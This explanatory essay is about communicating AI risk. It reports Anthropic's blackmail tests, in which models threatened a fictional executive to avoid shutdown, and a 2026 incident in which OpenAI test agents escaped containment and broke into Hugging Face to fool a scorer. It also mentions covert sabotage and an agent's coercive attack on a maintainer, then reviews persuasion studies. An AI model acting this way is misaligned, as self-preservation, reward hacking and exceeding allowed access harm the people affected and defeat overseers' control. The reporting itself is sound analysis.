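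In Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019), Jaan Tallinn said that people were "already starting to see the paperclip problem" in Facebook's AI. He described the AI as "optimizing the viewers" and credited the reasoning to Stuart Russell. Facebook's software chose posts to get more clicks, and it could get more by radicalising users, because radicalised people click more.

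Unlike the boat race, the Facebook example involved real money and billions of people, but its facts are disputed. During the 2020 US election, researchers switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in how polarised they were. The experiment couldn't rule out slower effects, or effects on society as a whole. Still, a speaker who uses Facebook as an example may have to win an argument about social media before getting to AI risk.

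### A blackmail test and its retellings

From 2025, explainers could point to laboratory tests of systems with much more agency. In the best-known test, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

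Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way out. In the story, colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind, and nobody who could overrule him was available. In some versions, the researchers also gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company was abandoning. The table shows how often two of the models used blackmail.

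| Situation | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of replacement, no conflicting goal | 0% | 0% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% | About 0% |
| Threat of replacement and conflicting goal | 96% | 80% |

None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone in the first situation, so the test doesn't show that AI systems blackmail people whenever they learn a secret. Anthropic also warned that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have prompted the models to use both, as if the details had been included for that purpose.

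An AFP article that Fortune (2025) ran in June said that Claude had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer" when threatened with being unplugged. The headline mentioned stress-testing, and about ten paragraphs later the article said that such behaviour appeared only in extreme scenarios. But it didn't say how often the behaviour occurred, didn't mention that the engineer was fictional, and left out the situation in which no model misbehaved. "Lashed back" also suggests anger, which nobody had measured.

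The article also omitted some of the more worrying results. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still blackmailed 37% of the time. In another version, they asked it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated it was a test. This result makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting, although a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

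Another report in Fortune (2025), published six days before the AFP article, did give rates. It listed four models besides Claude and said that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%. But seven of the 16 models scored lower, including Llama 4 Maverick at about zero. Anthropic probably contributed to this mistake, since the first chart in its report showed five popular models, all at 79% or more, and the full chart came much later.

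Writers can include the test conditions in a few words. Semafor's short item *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) gave the main condition, that the blackmail happened in simulations, in its headline and explained that both the company and the emails were fictional.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack. Many copies of the models, working as separate agents, found a way to message each other and get onto the internet, although OpenAI had meant to prevent both. Without being told to, they then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

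OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described the 1,200 agents as "thousands".

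The number 700 means little unless the audience knows how many agents could have joined, and the headline of Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) doesn't include that figure. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent took part. But most of those agents never took part in the messaging, and of the 533 that were active there during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. A speaker could honestly make the behaviour sound rare or nearly universal by citing only one of these percentages, so an audience should hear both.

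News reports also got the agents' apparent motive wrong at first. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to the test and that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents had worked out a way to produce the answers within hours. Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that they expected an automated scorer to check *how* they had found the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

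Forlini (2026) corrected the account of the motive in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and called the attack an "elaborate cover up". She explains that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, but repeating only the phrase "cover-up" will give the impression that they were hiding from people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

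The motive matters because stealing the answers is the kind of cheating a student might do, while trying to manipulate the process that judges you is closer to what people who worry about misalignment describe. The early reports therefore left out the part most relevant to AI risk. They were partly right, since some agents were trying to get the answers, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists attempts to look up solutions as a main cause.

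OpenAI's account also includes facts that a frightening version of the story would probably leave out. The models ran with fewer safeguards than the company's products. The agents concentrated on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 (out of 898 total) that no OpenAI model had solved. Some agents refused to take part. The attack didn't raise the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get around.

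Anyone who explains AI risk with a real incident has to keep up with new information about it, which isn't necessary with analogies to chess or apes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post from August, notes that OpenAI had already updated its account, and suggests that dated corrections are better than silent changes. Someone who learned the story in July and hasn't checked it since would still be telling audiences that the agents stole the answers.

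### Contrived tests and ordinary security failures

Critics of the blackmail test say the researchers got the result they were looking for. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, complained that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to produce the behaviour.

Anthropic's report openly describes revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely. This is a legitimate test, like loading a beam until it breaks, but the results are little evidence of how often models would behave this way at work. The researchers tuned the scenario on only two Claude models, and most of the others also resorted to blackmail, which is good evidence that many models are capable of it.

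In the test, the model resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. Nobody knows how often real working sessions put a model in a similar position. If, for illustration, one in 10 million did, and the model resorted to blackmail at the same rate, the risk in any one session would be tiny, but a billion sessions would produce about 96 cases.

Results also vary between models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a fictional research project to which each model had a stated objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on such results, because they had used some models more than others when searching for failures. They also mention that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original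 blackmail tests, so a speaker who still quotes 96% should say that the figure comes from a 2025 model.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a case of coercion outside any test. A volunteer who helps maintain widely used software rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This case weakens the claim that such behaviour happens only when researchers arrange it, though a single case doesn't show that the behaviour is common.

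Nobody designed the Hugging Face incident to produce bad behaviour, so critics are more likely to call it an ordinary security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, stresses the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and the warning signs it missed. OpenAI's own findings support much of this. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, and the company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop by a factor of more than 100.

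But poor security explains only how the agents got out. An ordinary program in a badly secured test environment doesn't leave it to attack another company unless a person directs it to. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the failure was as much one of alignment as of security. Both explanations seem right. Better barriers would have prevented this attack, but they would have been less important if the agents had been better aligned.

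The security explanation fits some other incidents better. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) made this sound like an escape. But bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) explains that a "configuration error" had given the models internet access, so they did not have to break out to get it. An audience would also need to know whether the models could tell real systems from practice targets, since attacking a company by mistake is a different failure from attacking it knowingly.

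### From a break-in to extinction

The July incident supports several parts of the argument for AI risk. The agents planned over several days and pursued something nobody had intended, and OpenAI took about a week to find out they had attacked Hugging Face. The boat in the 2016 game could only go in circles. OpenAI calls both cases reward hacking, and comparing them gives audiences a rough idea of how the same fault can become more serious as systems become more capable.

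However, the agents were after a test score, and nobody has shown that they wanted lasting power. Their activity fell once many of their runs had ended, and OpenAI began stopping the rest when it noticed them. People lost control of these systems for a while and then regained it. The claim about existential risk concerns systems that people could never bring back under control, and there is no example of one yet. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

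Anthropic did test whether models would let someone die. In a more extreme version of its scenario, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Most of the ten models in the results canceled it at least some of the time. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived". Even taken at face value, the result shows only a willingness to let one fictional man die, and can't be used to judge whether an AI system could kill everyone.

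There may also be incidents that nobody has noticed, and they could be milder or worse than the known ones. According to Chan's headline, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure hadn't detected the breaches themselves.

No real example can show extinction itself, so speakers still use analogies for the last part of the argument. OpenAI did so when it called the July incident a "warning shot". People fire warning shots on purpose and can usually aim the next one, but no one intended the July incident as a warning. The phrase also makes a worse incident sound almost certain, though whether one follows depends partly on what AI companies and governments do now.

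## What experiments show about persuasion

Most people who explain AI risk choose their analogies by instinct. Listeners' reactions are an unreliable guide, because people may nod without agreeing. A few researchers have given people a talk, an essay or some headlines about AI risk and measured their views afterwards. Concern usually rises a little. Researchers know much less about which explanations work best, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the pollution analogy.

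### Concern, salience and understanding

*Concern* is how worried people say they are about a subject when asked, while *salience* is how high it ranks among other subjects competing for their attention. The two can differ widely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed five countries in 2025, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

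*Understanding* is whether people can say what the argument claims and draw the right conclusions from it. Someone can be very concerned and still understand the argument poorly. Suppose a man rates his concern at 8 out of 10 because he expects robots to rise up out of hatred. By the measures used in most of the experiments below, a film that raised his rating to 10 would be a success, and a careful talk that corrected his mistake but lowered his rating to 6 would be a failure.

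### A lecture at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin raised counterarguments, asking, for instance, whether systems that learn from human writing might be better placed to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

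*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%.

About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 of them. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. The median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That looks like a much larger change because, when people answer in ranges, the median can only move by whole ranges.

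| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their answers the most, which makes sense if the talk gave them arguments that the others already knew. The pattern among experts is much weaker evidence, because only two changed their answers. Kestin and Soares also asked people only after the event how much they had known before it, so some may have called themselves newcomers because the talk impressed them.

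The audience wasn't much like the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. People who go to an evening talk with "everyone dies" in the title have already shown an interest in the subject, and we can't tell from their answers how people who would never attend might react.

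The survey also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without hearing the talk. Kestin, the moderator, and Soares, the speaker, acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher answers afterwards.

### How a gain can appear when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 100 people fill in the same survey before and after attending a talk on AI risk, and none of them changes their mind.

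1. Sixty-four remember which range they chose and choose it again.
2. Sixteen were unsure to begin with and choose a neighbouring range the second time. Eight go up and eight go down, so they cancel out.
3. The other 20 liked the speaker, can see what the organisers hope to find, and choose the next range up.

In the middle of the scale that Kestin and Soares used, the next range up is 20 points higher, so the average rises by 20 × 20/100 = 4 points. In total, 28 people have gone up and 8 have gone down. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in a thousand talks. The result would easily pass a test of statistical significance, but passing would rule out only chance as the explanation, not politeness.

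The Harvard result, with 29 up and 6 down, looks much like this one. That doesn't show the audience was merely being polite. The survey was anonymous, and newcomers also became more confident in their answers, which polite people would have less reason to report. But we can't tell from a before-and-after survey how much of the gain was real.

The answer options offered to participants can also produce a gain in measured concern. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts and report whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and he recruited the other 80 online. Participants could answer "less concerned", "no change", or slightly, moderately or much "more concerned", which Wilson scored from −1 to 3. The average was 1.50, and 79% of people said they were at least slightly more concerned.

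People who clicked at random would have averaged (−1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/5 = 1, and 60% of them would have seemed more concerned. Wilson's readers clearly weren't clicking at random, since only 2% chose "less concerned". But a question with one answer for less concern and three for more suggests which answer the researcher expects. Wilson calls it a definitive finding that short texts can influence concern. A safer conclusion is that most people, when asked this way, report that a text influenced them.

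### Essays, a placebo and a dummy argument

Scott Alexander ran a better-designed experiment, described in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). He used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign each of them one of five essays. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. Readers then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10.

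Concern rose by 0.5 points on average. People who had read about AI risk were significantly more concerned than those who had read the placebo, but Alexander found no significant difference between the four AI essays. A month later, the effect was still about two-thirds as strong.

Readers probably knew what Alexander hoped to find. He began his invitation, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), by saying that he had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk. One commenter suggested that readers of the AI essays might agree a little more out of politeness. The placebo essay, which was about simulations, does little to rule this out because it didn't put the same pressure on readers to worry about AI. Alexander asked only half the readers for their opinion beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier number to raise. Both halves gave similar results, but the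 commenter pointed out that readers who weren't asked beforehand could still be polite.

Dropout also weakens the evidence that the effect lasted a month. According to a commenter, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the second, a drop of 35%. If people who disliked the essays were less likely to return, the effect would seem to last longer than it did. The readers were also unusual, since only about 2% had never heard of the debate about AI risk and most of them presumably liked Alexander's writing.

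Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument. The average rating for whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and for whether it would then defeat humanity from 6.8 to 7.1. The essays stressed different steps, but none was clearly better than the others at persuading people of a particular step. Alexander suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their ratings. If so, the essays changed readers' overall impression more than their understanding of the argument, though he warns that his data were too noisy to be sure.

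In AI Impacts' informal poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. Each argument was introduced as being about how AI might threaten humanity, but one, included as a control, said only that AI might contribute a lot to music.

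In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. For the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The music argument did worse than most at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. So when people call an argument for AI risk compelling, they may not be responding to its content.

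The poll's set-up also affected its results. People changed their answers more often with a slider than with buttons, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

This suggests that mentioning objections can undo an argument's effect, which is a problem for speakers who want to be fair. But when Kestin raised objections with Soares at Harvard, estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares could answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts poll suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would be easy to test.

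### Which text works best

Wilson's four texts give different arguments for worrying about AI. One describes what experts think. Another compares AI to genies and King Midas, with the Tetris and boat-racing programs as examples. A third is an analogy, and the fourth tells a story in which people gradually hand control to AI. About 25 people read each text.

| Text | Average change in concern | Average change in support for regulation |
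|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes its goals literally | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| An eight-year-old heir | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 2.04 |

In Ajeya Cotra's analogy, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. As Wilson retells it, the child can't tell a trustworthy applicant from a flatterer or a schemer, because the worst applicants know how to pass any test a child can invent. The child stands for the people who train an AI, and the interviews stand for training. Readers can follow this without knowing any machine learning. But the analogy may wrongly suggest that AI systems arrive with fixed motives, as job applicants do, when training also shapes their motives.

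The story of gradual loss of control came first on both measures, but the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant. If all four were equally good at raising concern, differences at least this large would appear about 18% of the time. Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f) and treats it as a moderate effect on concern. But Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed from each other, so it would be zero if they had all raised concern by the same amount, however large.

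We can estimate how many readers a comparison like this needs. Let δ be the true difference between two texts and σ the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each text needs about

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

readers. In Wilson's data, σ is about 1.05, and the story beat the heir analogy by 0.52 points. If that gap is real, n is 16 × (1.05/0.52)², or about 65 readers per text. Wilson would have needed more than twice as many people.

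A study of experts had the same problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed roughly 1,090 people who work on AI and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk.

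Concern rose slightly, but Field couldn't show that any passage had an effect. He suggests that experts hold firm and coherent views of AI, either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't, and resist changing them. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. By the formula above, the study was reasonably likely to detect a difference between two passages only if it was at least 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect to expect from a text that takes less than five minutes to read.

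Field also asked the experts about ideas from AI safety research and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Among those who knew it well, 29% thought that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Experts may also know a term without understanding the argument behind it.

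Expert opinion came second of four arguments for raising concern in Wilson's pilot, but last of eleven in the AI Impacts poll. A reader noticed that the poll's version mentioned a 5% chance of extinction. Respondents had started with an average estimate of 24%, so some may have lowered their answers towards the experts' figure. A speaker who cites a 5% risk to alarm an audience may therefore reassure some of them instead.

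The most effective arguments in the poll were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, including people using catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next. This fits Michael Nielsen's view that listeners find it easier to worry about powerful tools than about machines that escape control. But the argument about many AI systems interacting, which is closest to Andrew Critch's case, was among the least effective. The main round had about 45 people per argument, and only one in five raised their estimate, so a few people could have changed the order.

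### Thinking machines and a "Doomsday" packet

Critics of anthropomorphic language say it makes people overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether it changes people's views. They recruited 900 Americans online and excluded those who did poorly on a reading test, leaving 815. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend products and videos, in one of two versions. The anthropomorphic version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

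Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues combined the answers into 13 measures. The evidence favoured wording having no effect on 12 of them and was inconclusive for the other.

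This is the best evidence available on wording, and it suggests that saying an AI "thinks" has little effect on people the first time they read it. It doesn't rule out effects that build up over years. The texts were also neutral descriptions of AI. The experiment didn't compare arguments for AI risk with and without the claim that an AI "wants" to survive, where the word might matter more.

A further 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks, one of which said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became more negative, and they became less confident in safety testing. For the change in opinion about AI's effect on society, Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, which means the results are that many times more likely if views changed than if they didn't. A Bayes factor that large makes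 it almost certain that people's answers changed, but it doesn't measure how much they changed.

The result for loss of control, the belief that people who explain AI risk most want to change, was inconclusive. The packet may have worsened readers' general opinion of AI without persuading them that people could lose control of it. But a group of 97 is small, and the questions about control and safety testing were different the second time, which may explain some of the changes or the lack of them. Hou and colleagues also looked only at changes within the Doomsday group, rather than comparing it with the 718 people who had read neutral texts and could have served as a control group.

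After reading the packet, people also used more anthropomorphic language when describing a conversation with a chatbot. The Bayes factor for this effect is 2.7, which researchers usually consider weak evidence, though Hou and colleagues call it strong.

### Extinction and the competition for attention

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short text, about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none.

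The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked the question on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests they had run.

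Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. In their second experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. In the third, which had more participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they would expect a few results to look significant by chance. In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones.

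This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of harm at once, at least for a few minutes after reading a headline. But the critics' argument is partly about salience. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time for hearings, even if one person can rate both harms as very serious. The experiments didn't measure whether talk of extinction takes up space and time that editors and politicians would otherwise give to present harms.

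Trippenbach and colleagues come closer to measuring salience. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages about AI at a time, from a total of 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Most groups of people ranked existential risk last or second to last, though those aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six topics.

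This method forces people to choose, so it shows which messages they prefer, but it can't show whether any message changed their minds. If all 18 messages had been highly persuasive, or all useless, some would still have ranked last. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't observe anyone doing either. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

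They attribute the poor result for existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about death, and suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with the subject. But the Harvard audience and the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study did respond to it. Both findings could be right, since a person may find a message persuasive when a researcher pays them to read it but scroll past it at home. Campaigners who want attention therefore have some reason to begin with jobs or children, but if they want people to understand existential risk, they would still have to explain it afterwards.

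### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a report about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. Students who read about a beast were more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, while those who read about a virus were more likely to suggest looking for root causes and improving education.

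In a second experiment, with 347 people online, the two reports differed by only one word. About 71% of those who read "beast" proposed stricter enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". That difference of 17 percentage points is larger than the gap Thibodeau and Boroditsky found between Republicans and Democrats. Yet when asked what had influenced them most, people usually pointed to the statistics.

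Further experiments suggested how this works. People who thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either metaphor showed no difference, so the word alone wasn't enough. In another test, people chose what to investigate next, such as schools or prisons. The metaphor influenced their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If this applies to AI, a speaker who opens by comparing AI to alien visitors will influence how the audience interprets the rest of the talk.

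But another team couldn't find the effect. In 2014, *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* described four experiments that added a version of the report without a metaphor. Two of them also measured people's preferences before they read it. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. The original experiments couldn't have revealed this, because they had neither a version without a metaphor nor a measurement of preferences before reading.

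Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in later work. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), people chose from a list of solutions instead of writing their own, and the metaphor still influenced them. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) found that public opinion about crime had shifted since the first experiments but that the metaphors still had some influence. It stresses that researchers need up-to-date information about opinion and carefully controlled texts.

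An effect that depends on such details may be real, but speakers can't count on it outside the laboratory. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected the public's own metaphors for AI, cites the crime experiments as evidence that metaphors can unconsciously change behaviour. But those experiments measured only what people would recommend for an imaginary city, and it is still unclear how reliably a metaphor affects even that.

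### The missing experiment on pollution

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear AI compared with pollution, climate change, a toxic environment, a bridge or an airliner. Wilson's study of the eight-year-old heir analogy is the clearest randomised test of an analogy for AI risk, but only about 25 people read the analogy. AI Impacts also tested an argument that AI would be like a second species, which resembles the comparison with apes, but did not test a version without the species comparison.

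Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give three groups the same short argument for AI risk, opening with pollution for one group, alien visitors for another and no comparison for the third. They could then ask whether rules for AI companies would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. People who reason from pollution should be more likely to say yes, since pollution doesn't try to get around rules. Unlike a question about how concerned people are, this question would show whether the analogy had led them to the false inference described earlier.

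For a yes-or-no question on which people are about evenly split, σ is 0.5, so the formula for the number of readers becomes n = 4/δ². Detecting a difference of 17 points, as in the crime experiment, would take about 140 people per group, and detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,600. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for a single experiment, so even the larger experiment is feasible.

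### Effects that recur and effects that rest on one study

Four of these studies measured concern or estimated risk on a numerical scale. To compare them roughly, we can divide each change by the length of its scale.

| Study | Comparison | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Before and after an essay | 0.5 on a scale of 1–10 | 6% |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after a talk | 6.4 on a scale of 0–100 | 6% |
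| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines or no headlines | 0.25 to 0.28 on a scale of 1–5 | 6–7% |
| AI Impacts | Before and after a short argument | 1.3 on a scale of 0–100 | 1% |

Small immediate increases are the most consistent finding, appearing across different years and kinds of material. However, only Hoes and Gilardi's figures come from a comparison with a control group, and all four results may partly reflect participants' politeness. An hour with Soares moved people about as far along the scale as five headlines did, but the questions and audiences were too different to conclude that headlines work as well as talks.

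Alexander, Wilson and Field also found no clear difference between the explanations each of them tested. Wilson's and Field's studies were too small to detect anything but a large difference. Alexander had thousands of readers, so he would probably have noticed if one of his four essays had been much better than the others.

Newcomers may be easier to persuade than people who know the subject. The Harvard survey shows this most clearly. In Alexander's experiment, people with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 overall, but he didn't consider the difference meaningful. The small response among Field's experts also fits the pattern, but the small sample could explain it equally well.

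Other results depend on a single study or team. Only Alexander checked whether the change lasted, and he stopped after a month. The finding that counterarguments can reverse an argument's effect comes mainly from 40 people in one round of the AI Impacts poll. The poor result for existential risk as a campaign message comes from one survey, run by people who argue for campaigning on jobs and children instead. The evidence that extinction headlines don't distract people is stronger because it comes from three large experiments, though the same team ran all three.

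None of these studies properly tested whether people understood the argument. AI Impacts only asked people whether they had understood it, and Hou and colleagues used their reading test to exclude careless readers. The studies also don't report what people did in the following months. A speaker choosing between two comparisons therefore has no good evidence that the less accurate one would persuade more people.

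## How explanations lose accuracy, and how to repair them

An explanation of AI risk can start out accurate and become false as people shorten and repeat it. In 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI. A newspaper then ran a headline saying that AI *was* our biggest existential threat. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticise catastrophe stories for claiming too much, also leave out the guess and the "probably" when they write that Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat".

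A speaker can fix a missing "probably" by adding it back. Other errors are harder to notice because the sentences that contain them may sound careful.

### "If" becomes "when"

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found that the papers often treated machine consciousness as a matter of time, although it is still an open question whether machines can be conscious. One paper divides the future of AI into two periods at "the moment when AI entities would acquire self-consciousness." It notes in the next sentence that people disagree about whether this is possible, but its timeline already presents the moment as a future event.

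The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls this error a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". Someone argues that if A happened, B would follow, and then starts discussing what to do about B. If A has a 30% chance of happening and B would follow half the time, the chance of reaching B through A is 15%, but a listener who has forgotten about A will think it is 50%.

### A premise hidden in the picture

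Reassuring comparisons can hide a disputed premise as well as alarming ones can. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a group of critics who expect a superintelligence to protect people because "we are as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours."

This assumes that AI will go on needing people. It needs them now to run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on, but companies are trying to automate that work, whereas people will need oxygen for as long as they live. People have also cleared a great deal of forest despite needing plants. The critics say elsewhere that a takeover would require a fully automated economy, which they think is far off, but a listener who remembers only the plant analogy won't know that the argument depends on this.

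### A remedy that comes with the comparison

For over a decade, the US military called the internet "cyberspace" and treated it as another domain of conflict, like land, sea and air. According to Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), this metaphor expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. If officials had compared computer viruses to diseases instead, they might have put more of their effort into the equivalent of vaccination, such as updating old software.

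Maas describes how comparisons influence a technology from its invention to its treatment in court. Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled an early model. In copyright cases, artists have called image generators "collage tools", which suggests copying. Defenders reply that they are more like an inspector who measures every picture, which suggests fair use. A maker's liability for what its chatbot writes may likewise depend on whether American courts think the chatbot is more like an author or a search engine, which has some legal protection for other people's content.

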